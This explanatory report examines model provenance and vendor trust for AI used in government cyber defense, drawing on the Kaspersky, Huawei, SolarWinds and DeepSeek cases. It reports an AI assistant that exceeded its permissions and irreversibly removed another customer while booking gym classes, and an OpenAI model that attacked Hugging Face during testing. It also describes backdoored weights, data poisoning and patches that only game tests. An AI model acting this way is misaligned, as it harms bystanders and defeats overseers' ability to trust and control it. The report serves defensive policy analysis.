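# Model provenance and vendor trust in AI used for national cyber defense

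## What it means to trust a supplied AI model on a defended network

Model provenance is the record of who made an AI model, what data and earlier models they used, and who handled it before it reached its user. Vendor trust is confidence that the supplier will not misuse, alter or withhold the product, and that nobody will force the supplier to compromise it. Both matter in national cyber defense because governments now run AI models on the networks they protect, and most of those models come from outside companies. Neither term covers the aims a model learned during training, so a model delivered intact by an honest supplier may still act on aims that nobody chose.

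### Uses in cyber defense, and the access each needs

Defenders used various kinds of AI for decades before language models. According to GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a study by the US Congress's audit office, the newer generative tools help them analyze network traffic, search source code for flaws and process large volumes of network data quickly. Much of this work is sorting alerts, because sensors on a big network raise more than people can read and many are false alarms. Some tools also write patches to correct flawed software. Others act as agents, carrying out a series of steps on their own and adjusting to what they find.

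How much access a model needs depends on the job, and a British pilot in 2026 needed very little. According to the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, staff from nine government organisations used frontier models, the most capable then available, to scan code that the government had already published. One team passed each body of code through six AI stages, each challenging the previous stage's results, and then had a person check every line of the output. The month's work produced 407 findings and cost £13,000 in tokens, the units of text by which suppliers bill. In one case, an outsider could make a government project's automation run commands of their choosing by posting a specially written comment on a proposed code change. Because published code had already been through review, departments could send it to the model companies with little extra checking. That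 reasoning will not apply to the pilot's next phase, which extends to closed-source code.

American civilian defenders seem to have gone further already. *CISA Deploys Anthropic’s Mythos AI to Hunt Vulnerabilities in U.S. Government Code* (Paganini, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency runs Anthropic's Mythos model on federal code repositories. Reuters relied on three unnamed sources, neither the agency nor the company commented on the record, and the scope is unknown. If the repositories include unpublished code, the model's output amounts to a list of vulnerabilities that no outsider could otherwise compile. Other defensive work requires letting the model see live systems. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models,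 used models to look for faulty settings in its own cloud platform.

AI agents require the most trust. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026) describes Project Griffin, a US Army pilot for agents that take in feeds from the Army's network sensors and respond to intruders automatically. The agents would issue commands through software that already controls the Army's computers, such as Microsoft Defender. SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats* (2026) lists changing firewalls and patching flaws among the possible actions. The Army also wants a record of everything the agents do, a "master kill switch" and an undo function. In October it picked two commercial suppliers, Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology, to support the project (Harper, 2026, *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity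 initiative*).

Army Cyber Command, which operates and defends the Army's networks, has its own task force for building AI agents. It trains them in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and then lets them into the Army's part of the Pentagon network under human oversight, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026). The commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said that a person stays in the loop on all of this work and that a board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised. He also said that an agent could finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months, according to *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026). That speed conflicts with keeping a person in the loop. If six months' worth of work arrives every two days, nobody can check it closely, and there will be pressure to check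 less.

Access also makes any failure more damaging. In joint guidance, the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warn that an attacker who takes over an agent inherits its "excessive privileges", according to ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments*.

### Weights, training and where a model runs

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that combines them with the user's text to compute what should come next. Training sets the weights. Starting from random values, a computer repeatedly has the model predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing and code, then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Later rounds of training score the model's whole answers or actions and make those that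 scored well more likely.

No programmer writes down the rules that the finished model follows. An inspector can read ordinary source code line by line and may find an instruction that should not be there, but a model's weights are billions of numbers whose combined effect appears only when the model runs.

A hosted model runs on the servers of its supplier or a cloud company, so users send their text to those servers and receive the answer back. One example is MDASH, a Microsoft tool that uses teams of agents to find software flaws and test whether attackers could exploit them. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Microsoft brings AI vulnerability-hunting tool to government cloud*, reported that selected agencies could preview it in the government cloud. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, modify and run on their own machines. When a cloud company runs an open-weight model for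 its customers, the model is also hosted, and the customers' data goes to that company.

Choosing open weights means giving up less skill than it used to. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the same UK institute (AISI), found that the best open-weight models of mid-2026 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The tests measured skill at attack, so they are only a rough guide to how well a model reviews code, though the British pilot found that many models near the frontier scan code about equally well once people have broken the task down properly. Open-weight models also cost less to use. At advertised rates, a long simulated attack that cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost roughly $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

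Both of those cheaper models come from Chinese companies. The US defense act for fiscal year 2026 bans certain foreign AI products, including DeepSeek's (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). So a government often has the least trust in the makers of the models it can control most fully after obtaining them.

### Five things that can go wrong

1. Data reaches the host. Whoever uses a hosted model has to send it the material to work on, which in cyber defense may include unpublished code or lists of unfixed flaws. The host may have decent reasons for keeping it. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data with its Fable 5 model so that it could study attempts to get around the model's safeguards, as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains.

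2. Someone tampers with the files. An intruder on a download site, or anyone else who handles a copy, can swap the weights for altered ones. Some file formats for weights can also hold ordinary program code, which runs as soon as a computer loads the file. That is plain malware, and it works the same way whatever the model is like.

3. Someone plants a backdoor in the weights, a behavior that stays hidden until a particular input, the trigger, appears. An insider can do this during training. An outsider can try it through data poisoning, which means adding chosen examples to the material that the model learns from. The files may then match the supplier's originals exactly and contain no malware at all. Researchers have built such models on purpose in order to study them.

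4. The supplier changes, restricts or withdraws the product. On June 12, 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both models for every customer because it saw no other way to comply. The order came just as British departments were reporting their results, and Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*, could not say what it would mean for their work. Washington lifted the restrictions about three weeks later, according to the broadcaster DW. Australian agencies got Fable back but not Mythos, the model better suited to security work, as Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic’s Fable AI but not Mythos* reported.

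5. The model learned goals that nobody intended. Training strengthens whatever scores well, and a score can miss part of what the trainers wanted. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), that country's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, saw a small example in August 2026. A user had asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. It altered the booking system to reserve places beyond the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. ASD (2026) called this a case of goal misalignment and of specification gaming, where a system satisfies the letter of a task by a route its user would have refused. One episode cannot settle whether the assistant had a lasting aim of its own or merely took a bad shortcut. On a defended network either would be a problem.

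The risks of data exposure, tampered files, backdoors and withdrawal all depend on where a model came from, who supplies it and who handled it along the way. A government can investigate those things much as it investigates any contractor, but it needs to find out more than whether the supplier is honest. Anthropic objected to the June order and obeyed it the same day, so a customer had to worry about the supplier's government as well as the supplier. Data poisoning can also affect an honest developer that collects text from the open internet.

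A model can develop unintended goals even when the developer is loyal, the training data is clean and nobody has tampered with the files, because these goals come from the same ordinary process that makes the model useful. They resemble backdoors in that both are stored in the weights and may go undetected in testing. If a model misses a serious flaw, the defender may be unable to tell which of the two is responsible. But someone has to plant a backdoor, so evidence about who had access to the training and who stood to gain is relevant. That evidence is almost useless for a goal that nobody planted. The supplier's skill still matters, because a careful developer will catch and correct more bad behavior than a careless one, but the supplier's nationality and loyalty matter much less.

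Official documents only partly reflect this division. Basumallik and colleagues describe a section of the 2026 defense act that orders the Pentagon to write security requirements for AI systems. The dangers they cite from it are insider threats, data poisoning and adversarial tampering, all of which involve an enemy or a traitor. The Five Eyes guidance, ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), covers behavior risks under a separate heading from privileges and from design and configuration. Wayne Sok, who manages products for the Army's defensive cyber arm, made the distinction in passing when he discussed an OpenAI model that had attacked the machine learning company Hugging Face during testing. He called the attack a "reality check," pointed out that it was unintended, and asked his audience to think about what adversaries would do on purpose.

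### One open-weight model, run offline

Suppose a tax agency wants to check the unpublished code behind its filing system. An engineer downloads an open-weight model from a public site and carries it on a drive to a room of computers with no outside connection. The model reads the code there, lists flaws and drafts patches. Staff review the patches and take the ones they accept back to the live system.

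An agency that runs the model on its own machines keeps its code and the model's findings from the developer. It also mostly avoids the risk of losing access to the model. An agency relying on Fable 5 for reviews in June 2026 would have lost access to it for nearly three weeks, whereas a local copy keeps working whatever happens to the developer. The developer may still keep later versions closed, and the agency's own government may order it to remove the model. The agency also loses any misuse monitoring and fixes that a host would provide after release.

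Any tampering would have happened before the drive entered the room. Malware in the file would run on the isolated computers just as it would elsewhere. It could not send anything out, but it could alter the code stored there, which will go back to the live system. The agency can guard against a swapped file by computing a digital fingerprint, a short string derived from the file's contents, and comparing it with the one the developer published. A match shows that the agency has the file the developer released, but not what the developer put into it.

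A planted backdoor survives when a model is moved to an isolated computer, because the weights don't change and the backdoor doesn't need a network to work. The model might overlook one type of flaw whenever a certain phrase appears nearby, or write a patch that introduces a new vulnerability. The trigger could arrive in the code under review, since government software often includes open-source components that strangers help write. An employee who believes the review went well could then carry the flawed code out of the isolated environment.

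Unintended goals survive it as well. The developer may, in good faith, have trained the model by rewarding patches that passed automatic tests, and the model may have learned to get tests to pass, even with a patch that leaves the hole open. Isolation at least limits the harm. A model that only produces text for people to read can mislead them or waste their time, but an agent with the same tendency and the powers envisaged in Project Griffin could change a firewall. In May, ASD (2026) advised confining agents to low-risk tasks, restricting their privileges and monitoring them continuously. This advice is useful here partly because it works without anyone knowing why a model misbehaves.

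The agency could go further and train a model itself, on its own premises. It would then have no vendor to trust and would know the model's history firsthand, although disloyal staff and poisoned data could still do harm. It would also train the model the way companies do, by scoring its outputs and adjusting its weights, and would be no better able to tell what goals the model had learned.

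## What the Kaspersky, Huawei and SolarWinds cases showed

Governments were assessing software suppliers long before they bought AI models, and three cases show how much they were able to find out. The United States removed the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software from government networks without proving that the company had sabotaged anything. British inspectors spent years reading the code of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, and found hundreds of flaws that they did not blame on the Chinese government. SolarWinds, an American company that few people distrusted, sent its customers a software update containing a Russian intelligence service's code.

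### Kaspersky: access and foreign law

Antivirus software has to inspect everything on a computer, so it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where its access is unrestricted. Its maker also constantly sends it new signatures, the patterns it uses to recognize malware. Anyone who installs it therefore gives the maker deep and lasting access. In 2017 American officials began to worry about giving that access to Kaspersky, which had its headquarters in Moscow. At one hearing, Senator Marco Rubio asked six intelligence chiefs whether they would put Kaspersky software on their own computers, and all six said no, according to Judge Tatel's 2018 appeals court opinion in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security*.

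In September 2017, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered federal agencies to remove Kaspersky products. Under the order, *BOD 17-01*, agencies had 30 days to find the products, 60 to plan their removal and 90 to start removing them. The order exempted national security systems, which follow separate rules, and did not cover Kaspersky code inside other companies' products. DHS did not need proof of an attack, because the statute behind such orders requires only a "known or reasonably suspected" threat, vulnerability or risk (quoted in DHS, 2017).

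Congress closed both gaps in December. Starting in October 2018, Section 1634 of the defense act for fiscal year 2018 barred every part of the federal government from using any hardware, software or service that Kaspersky had developed, even in part.

Kaspersky sued, arguing that Congress had punished it by statute without a trial, which the US Constitution forbids. In its complaint, Kaspersky Lab (2018) pointed out that DHS officials had told Congress they had no conclusive evidence that the company had ever helped anyone breach government systems.

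The appeals court accepted that the law singled Kaspersky out, so the remaining question was whether losing the government's business was a punishment. The main test is whether the burden is so far out of proportion to the government's claimed protective purpose that the purpose must be a pretense. Judge Tatel found that it was not, because an intrusion through Kaspersky could do enormous harm, its probability was "not insignificant", and the company remained free to sell to everyone else. Congress did not have to wait for provable damage before acting. The ordinary procedure for blacklisting a contractor would not have been enough, because it stops future contracts but does not remove installed software.

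Congress had mainly heard three claims from a DHS official: that some Kaspersky officials had ties to Russian intelligence, that Russian law let the intelligence agencies compel the company's help and intercept traffic crossing Russian networks, and that antivirus software has broad access to the machines it protects. Another witness said Russia could get in through Kaspersky without the company's willing cooperation. If so, even solid proof of the company's good faith would not have ruled out the risk. The court did not check these claims. It read the hearings to learn what Congress had been told, and said it was not relying on them for their truth. The ruling therefore establishes that the US government may drop a supplier on reasonable suspicion, but it establishes very little about Kaspersky. A few weeks later, Congress made the approach general in the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain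 Security Act, which lets officials issue exclusion and removal orders without a new statute for each company.

In June 2024 the Commerce Department extended the ban to private customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) explains the reasoning in more detail. Kaspersky had not disputed that it must comply with requests from the FSB, Russia's security service. Through the company, Russia could read customers' files, insert malware into an update or withhold new malware signatures from chosen victims. It could also ask Kaspersky which machines were running vulnerable software and attack them by other means. Inspecting Kaspersky's code would not reveal this last method, because it needs no malicious code.

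Kaspersky offered safeguards, including changes to its American staff and operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security rejected them because employees in Russia would keep their technical access, managers could rewrite the company's data policies, and engineers could design weaknesses into the source code. The bureau's detailed responses are in a confidential appendix, so outsiders cannot judge how good the rejected proposals were. New sales had to end by July 20, and updates to existing customers by September 29. Training and purely informational services stayed legal, presumably because they give the company no access to customers' computers.

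A government can fairly easily establish where a supplier is headquartered, which laws it is subject to and what access it has, and can act on those facts before anything goes wrong. The drawback is that a supplier can't clear itself through good conduct, because it can't rule out what its government might one day order it to do. The same reasoning applies to any supplier in the same country with similar access.

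### Huawei: reading the code

Britain allowed Huawei to sell its products there and inspected them. In November 2010 the company opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei owned it, but its roughly 40 staff needed the same clearance as members of the intelligence services, and Ernst & Young audited its independence every year. From 2014 an oversight board reported on its work to the prime minister's National Security Adviser. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's technical authority on cyber security, chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. All the members, including the Huawei executive, approved the critical reports of 2018 to 2021.

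The inspectors read source code, the text that programmers write. Telecoms equipment runs binaries, the machine instructions that a program called a compiler builds from that text. Huawei supplied source code to Banbury and binaries to the phone companies. Reading the source code protects nobody unless the binaries were built from it. To check this, inspectors have to build the source code independently, compare the result with the delivered binary, and account for any differences. The board called this binary equivalence.

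The centre first tried to rebuild Huawei's products from source code in 2011, but failed because Huawei's headquarters had been sending only some of the code. Huawei delivered the rest by the end of 2017, but the centre then faced the worse problem that the company could not reliably reproduce its own products. Huawei's build machines held files left over from earlier builds, some of its compilers could produce different output from the same input, and components with identical version numbers differed. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) concluded that nobody could be confident the inspected code was the code in use until Huawei repaired the process. These faults would have helped a supplier hide something, but they seem to have been caused by disorganization.

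The board's findings became less favorable as it learned more. In its *2016 Annual Report* and again in 2017, it concluded that the arrangements had sufficiently mitigated the risks to national security. Those were its most favorable findings, and they rested partly on years when the centre had incomplete code. The *Annual Report 2018* offered "only limited assurance". Huawei had achieved a repeatable build for only one of four trial products, and no British operator could deploy that version. The 2019 report recorded no material progress. By the *Annual Report 2020*, the centre had matched eight product builds, but only as a special project for Britain, and the NCSC doubted that it would last. In the *Annual Report 2021*, the board credited Huawei with fixing many of the specific faults the board had named, but saw no overall improvement in the company's engineering quality.

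That quality was poor. In 2018 the centre examined 39 products and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues, including default passwords and elementary memory errors. In 2019 it found flaws in broadband equipment so serious that operators had to take extraordinary measures. Huawei's fix added a command that switched off some of the product's defenses. The NCSC blamed weak engineering and did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused any of these defects. It warned that many kinds of attacker could exploit them.

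Huawei read too much into the board's opinion. Its rotating chairman, Guo Ping, said the 2019 report confirmed that there were no backdoors in its equipment (Huawei, 2019). But the opinion covered only the defects the centre had found, in code that the centre mostly could not match to the delivered product. A deliberate flaw can also look exactly like a careless one, so Britain had learned much more about Huawei's competence than about its intentions.

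In January 2020, after two years of "limited assurance", the British government was still prepared to allow Huawei's equipment under restrictions, with the centre's work as one of the conditions. Then in May the United States tightened its export rules on foreign-made products that depend on American technology. Huawei had already begun replacing American components, and the inspectors expected the redesigned hardware to take more effort to examine. They were already stretched, with five versions of one 5G base station in use across four operators. The HCSEC Oversight Board later explained that the NCSC feared it could no longer give sufficient assurance about some products and advised operators to stop buying them. On July 14 the government announced that Huawei would be out of Britain's 5G networks by 2027. The stated reason was that American export rules had made the equipment too hard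 to inspect, not sabotage or bad code. American officials had also been pressing Britain to drop the company, so this may not have been the only reason.

### SolarWinds: a trusted supplier's signed update

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, a program that monitors the equipment on large networks and often holds the passwords needed to do so. In September 2019 intruders got into the company's systems. The US government later identified them as the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. That autumn they tested whether they could insert harmless code into Orion unnoticed.

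In February 2020 the attackers planted a program on the machine that built SolarWinds' Orion software. According to CrowdStrike, a security company that helped with the investigation, the program waited for a build to start, swapped one source file for an altered version, and put the original back when the build had finished. SolarWinds then signed the result. A digital signature lets a customer verify that a file came from whoever holds the signing key and that nobody has changed it since it was signed. The altered software passed both checks because the attackers changed it before SolarWinds signed it.

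Customers began receiving the update in March 2020. The hidden code stayed dormant for up to two weeks, then contacted a server controlled by the attackers, who could then choose which victims to pursue. SolarWinds told the US securities regulator that fewer than 18,000 customers might have installed the update. According to the White House's count in February 2021, the attackers had gone on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, well under one percent of that number. The code went undetected until December 2020, when the security firm FireEye found it while investigating a theft of its own tools.

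Officials applying the reasoning that excluded Kaspersky would have cleared SolarWinds, because it was an American company under American law. Someone reading the stored source code would probably have found nothing either, since the altered file existed only while a build was running. Rebuilding Orion from the stored code on a separate machine might have exposed the tampering, because the result would not have matched the signed update. Britain struggled to perform this same check on Huawei. The check also requires the second machine to have tools that have not been compromised, because a compiler can itself carry a backdoor, as the computer scientist Ken Thompson argued in 1984.

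### What carries over to model weights

The argument against Kaspersky, based on its access and on foreign law, applies almost unchanged to hosted models, because their suppliers can also see customers' data and alter the product. An AI agent like the one the US Army wants could do about as much damage as antivirus software. The argument is weaker against an open-weight model on an isolated machine, because the developer can affect it only through what it put into the weights before release.

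The Bureau of Industry and Security worried about other companies building Kaspersky's code into their own products, because a buyer might not know whose software it was running. AI models raise the same problem, since a company can train a foreign open-weight model further and sell it under a new name.

The SolarWinds attack also has a close counterpart in AI. Training is the equivalent of a software build, and an intruder who changes the training data or the training program can corrupt a model's weights before the developer releases them. A developer that uses model signing, which applies digital signatures to weights, would then sign the corrupted version, just as SolarWinds signed its compromised update.

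British inspectors could read Huawei's code but could not show that it was the code in use. Open-weight models present nearly the reverse problem. A government can easily confirm by fingerprint that the model it tested is the one it runs, but it can't read the weights. With a hosted model, it can't read the weights either, and it usually has only the host's word for which weights are in use.

Rebuilding a large model to check it is also much harder than rebuilding a program. Recompiling a program takes little computing power, and good engineering makes the output repeatable. To retrain a large model, an inspector would need the full training data, which developers rarely publish, and a lot of computing power. The new weights would probably still differ from the originals, because chips that do many calculations at once may add numbers in a different order each time, and the tiny rounding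 differences build up over a long training run. A mismatch would therefore not be evidence of tampering, although it would have been with Orion.

Even a perfect match would not show what goals a model had learned. The HCSEC Oversight Board similarly warned that linking Huawei's source code to binaries provides no assurance of quality or security. Of the problems in these cases, Huawei's flaws are the most like unintended goals, because apparently nobody planted them and knowing who owned the company did not help to locate them. Britain dealt with the flaws by finding the bad code, making Huawei rewrite it and relying on the phone companies' network controls to limit the harm in the meantime. An AI developer cannot find and rewrite a bad goal in a model the way Huawei could rewrite bad code, but it can train the model further and test whether the behavior has gone. The customer will still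 need the network controls.

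## Restrictions on DeepSeek and other foreign models, and the reasons given

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, became famous in January 2025 with a cheap reasoning model that matched American rivals. Within weeks, governments were telling their staff to delete it. They mainly argued, as the United States had about Kaspersky, that the company could see its users' data and that its government could demand that data.

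The argument is stronger for DeepSeek's app and website, which send whatever a user types to the company's servers in China, than for its published model weights. People can run those on their own machines without sending the company any data. Some restrictions cover only the app, while others cover every DeepSeek model or even other companies' products.

### The first bans, in 2025

In late January 2025 the US Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek for any purpose, citing security and ethical concerns about its origin and use. NASA followed about a week later, noting that DeepSeek's servers were outside the United States. Administrators at the House of Representatives warned staff against using it because attackers were already exploiting DeepSeek to deliver malware. There was no government-wide rule, so each agency decided for itself. *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*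 (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department also blocked it.

Some states moved just as fast. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) reports that governors or their officials restricted DeepSeek in Texas, New York and Virginia, while legislators in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills that would also cover other Chinese models. The Governor of Virginia's *EO 46*, signed on February 11, gave employees and contractors until the next day to delete DeepSeek's applications from state devices. It also forbids anyone, including visitors, to use them over the state's wireless networks.

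Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Executive Order 46 banning the use of DeepSeek AI* summarizes the governor's several different reasons for the ban. He feared that the Chinese government could access users' data, a concern about the supplier and the laws that govern it. He also cited studies showing that DeepSeek transmitted data unencrypted, a flaw in the app that exposes users to anyone who can intercept their traffic. The same studies found that users could easily jailbreak the model, or talk it out of its restrictions, and that it failed to block harmful prompts. These are faults in the model's behavior, so they come with the weights wherever the model runs. Yet the order bans only applications that DeepSeek developed, so a state employee who ran the downloaded weights through another company's software could reasonably argue that it did not apply.

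Other governments mostly cited concerns about data. Taiwan told its agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to avoid DeepSeek because of the risk of leaks across its border. Australia ordered it off government systems on February 4, citing the amount of data the company collects and the risk that a foreign government could demand it in ways that conflict with Australian law. South Korea restricted it on government computers the same month over data collection and possible leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

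The Czech cyber security agency, NÚKIB, considered more carefully where the model runs. In its July 2025 warning, it gave the usual reasons, which were how DeepSeek transfers and handles data and what Chinese law allows. But it exempted DeepSeek's open models if an organization runs them locally, can inspect the code and prevents any contact with DeepSeek's servers. This exemption is sensible if the concern is data, though the inspection condition provides less assurance than it seems to because inspection cannot extend to the weights.

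### What the 2026 defense act covers

Congress restricted DeepSeek in the defense act for fiscal year 2026, which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. Section 1532 applies to the Pentagon and section 6604 to the intelligence agencies.

*AI Supply Chain and Security*, by the law firm Freshfields, reads the provisions of section 1532 as aimed mainly at DeepSeek and its parent, High Flyer. This is more accurate than the common reading of the section as a ban on all Chinese AI. *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, describes section 1532 as prohibiting AI systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes it in much the same way.

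The wording of the section, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, settles the matter. It uses two similar terms with very different consequences:

- "Covered artificial intelligence" means any AI developed by DeepSeek or High Flyer, by an entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or by one in which it holds at least a 20 percent stake. The Secretary of Defense had to require its removal from Pentagon systems within 30 days, by January 17, 2026.
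- A "covered artificial intelligence company" is any AI supplier that is domiciled in one of the four countries, appears on certain US government lists, or is under one of those countries' unmitigated ownership, control or influence. Within the same 30 days, the Secretary had only to "consider" issuing guidance to remove such a company's AI, and only where he determined that it posed a risk to national security.

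So Congress left the Secretary to decide whether to ban Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi, two other Chinese families of open-weight models, from Pentagon systems. The Pentagon has put Alibaba on its list of Chinese military companies. The listing restricts contracts with Alibaba, but an engineer can download Qwen's weights for free without buying anything from the company.

Section 1532 bars contractors from using DeepSeek's or High Flyer's AI to perform a Pentagon contract, but they may still use it for other customers. Any guidance the Secretary issues against another company's AI would also restrict contractors only in their Pentagon work. He can waive the bans case by case for research, testing, military and intelligence operations or mission-critical functions if he takes steps to reduce the risk. A Pentagon laboratory can therefore get permission to study a DeepSeek model.

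Section 6604 required the Director of National Intelligence to write standards within 60 days for removing DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies' national security systems, including those that contractors run for them. National security systems are those used for intelligence, military command, weapons and similar work. The standards must include exceptions for research and national security purposes. According to the text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, the section covers "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service." Section 1532 covers any AI that DeepSeek developed, which clearly includes its weights, but it is much less clear whether weights running inside an agency's own software count as "the DeepSeek application."

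The two sections could leave intelligence agencies under inconsistent rules. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, so section 1532 keeps DeepSeek's weights off its systems. The CIA is not part of the Pentagon, and the text of section 6604 restricts it less. The Director could remove this difference by writing broad standards.

A wider ban was still pending when Congress passed the defense act. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in June 2025, would require the government to keep a public list of AI from the same four countries and bar federal agencies from using it, with exceptions. When DHS moved against DeepSeek in 2026, it relied on a 2018 law.

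### How an exclusion order works

That law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, grew out of the directive against Kaspersky, as Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* explains.

A case begins when someone inside or outside the government refers a supplier or product to the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a group of officials from several agencies. The council studies public and non-public information and may recommend that agencies stop buying the product, remove it, or both. The supplier gets notice of the recommendation and 30 days to argue against it.

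The council cannot issue the order, so its recommendation goes to three officials who can, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). The Secretary of Homeland Security can issue orders for civilian agencies. The Secretary of Defense can issue them for the Pentagon and for most national security systems elsewhere in government. The Director of National Intelligence can issue them for the intelligence agencies and for systems that hold sensitive compartmented information (SCI), a tightly restricted class of intelligence. A supplier subject to an order can ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it, but has few other options.

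Officials first used the procedure against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm. The Director of National Intelligence excluded it from intelligence contracts and SCI systems in an order that took effect on July 11, 2025. The order became public on September 18 and has no end date, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025). Evidently officials can exclude a supplier that does not come from one of the four countries in the defense act.

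Contractors must do some of the enforcement. A standard contract clause, FAR 52.204-30, bars them from supplying an excluded product to the government or using one to perform the contract. PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* notes that they must also keep checking SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, for new orders during the contract. The clause requires a check at least every three months, and a contractor that finds a banned product must report it within three business days.

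Lawyers writing in the National Law Review about the Acronis order advised contractors to check whether an order applies to any of their contracts, and then make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether they sell or use the banned company's products. They complained that regulators had never explained what counts as "use". This is a difficulty with AI because a programmer might ask a banned model one question while writing software for an agency, and nothing in the delivered software would show it.

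The inquiry is also limited to information the contractor already holds, and the clause does not require an audit. If a contractor bought a product from a company that had renamed a Chinese model, it could search its records in good faith and find no evidence of the model's origin.

### The Homeland Security order on DeepSeek

DHS used this procedure in Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01. Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued the order months before it appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on October 20, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the order lists a release date of July 24, and Nagle's *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (2026) also dates it to July. Johnson dates Mullin's letter June 26.

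The order requires civilian agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates and to take these companies' products off approved lists and online government marketplaces. Agencies must either "immediately" remove the products they already have or seek an exception. The order is stricter than the Kaspersky directive because it has no 90-day delay and also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations." It exempts national security systems and sensitive compartmented information (SCI) systems and, as The Korea Times points out, does not bind private businesses or individuals.

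An agency that wants an exception must request it in writing within 60 days of the order, show a "compelling justification", such as harm to a mission-critical function, and describe any other safeguards it could use. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency decides whether to grant the exception. If the 60 days ran from July 24, they ended on September 22, four weeks before publication. Agencies presumably had the order by then, but a company selling them a DeepSeek-based product may have learned of it too late to help them request an exception. Until removal is complete, DHS encourages agencies to monitor traffic into and out of their networks, add logging and flag unusual activity.

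Mullin wrote that DeepSeek's models present "multiple threat vectors", and most of those he listed concern data and Chinese law. DeepSeek is a private company in China with servers there, and Chinese law gives the country's cyber and intelligence services wide authority to access private companies' infrastructure. Users give DeepSeek personal information when they open an account, and the company may track their devices. Officials or contractors might also type sensitive material into a prompt. Combined with public data, this information could give China useful intelligence about Americans or government programs.

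Two of the reasons are about software. Mullin cited outside research that found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app, and he wrote that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities." Bot Mutiny's detailed account quotes no other sentence about the models themselves. Those vulnerabilities could include a planted backdoor, but Mullin wrote only that the models "may" contain them, and the footnotes Bot Mutiny lists cite DeepSeek's privacy policy, a House committee report and an analysis of the iPhone app. None of the reported reasons concerns goals that a model might have learned by accident.

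The main argument also applies well beyond DeepSeek. As Johnson observes, some of Mullin's privacy concerns could apply equally to American models, and officials have worried about other Chinese ones. Yet DeepSeek is the only AI company the order names. A civilian agency could replace DeepSeek with Moonshot AI's Kimi and still comply, though Moonshot is subject to the same Chinese laws. This is because suppliers are judged one at a time, and the council may get to the others later. For now, a Chinese company's absence from the order is weak evidence that its models are safer.

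On September 8, too late to be a reason for the order, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI also accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. According to their advisory, which Bot Mutiny quotes, the companies extracted "billions of tokens" from leading American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The accusation concerns the source of DeepSeek's abilities and the harm to American AI companies, but a defender can learn little from it about whether a DeepSeek model would sabotage a network.

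| US rule | Systems covered | What it bars | Other Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1532 | Pentagon systems and devices; contractors' work on Pentagon contracts | All AI developed by DeepSeek, High Flyer and companies tied to High Flyer | Only if the Secretary of Defense issues guidance |
| Section 6604 | National security systems run by or for intelligence agencies | The DeepSeek application and its successors | Not covered |
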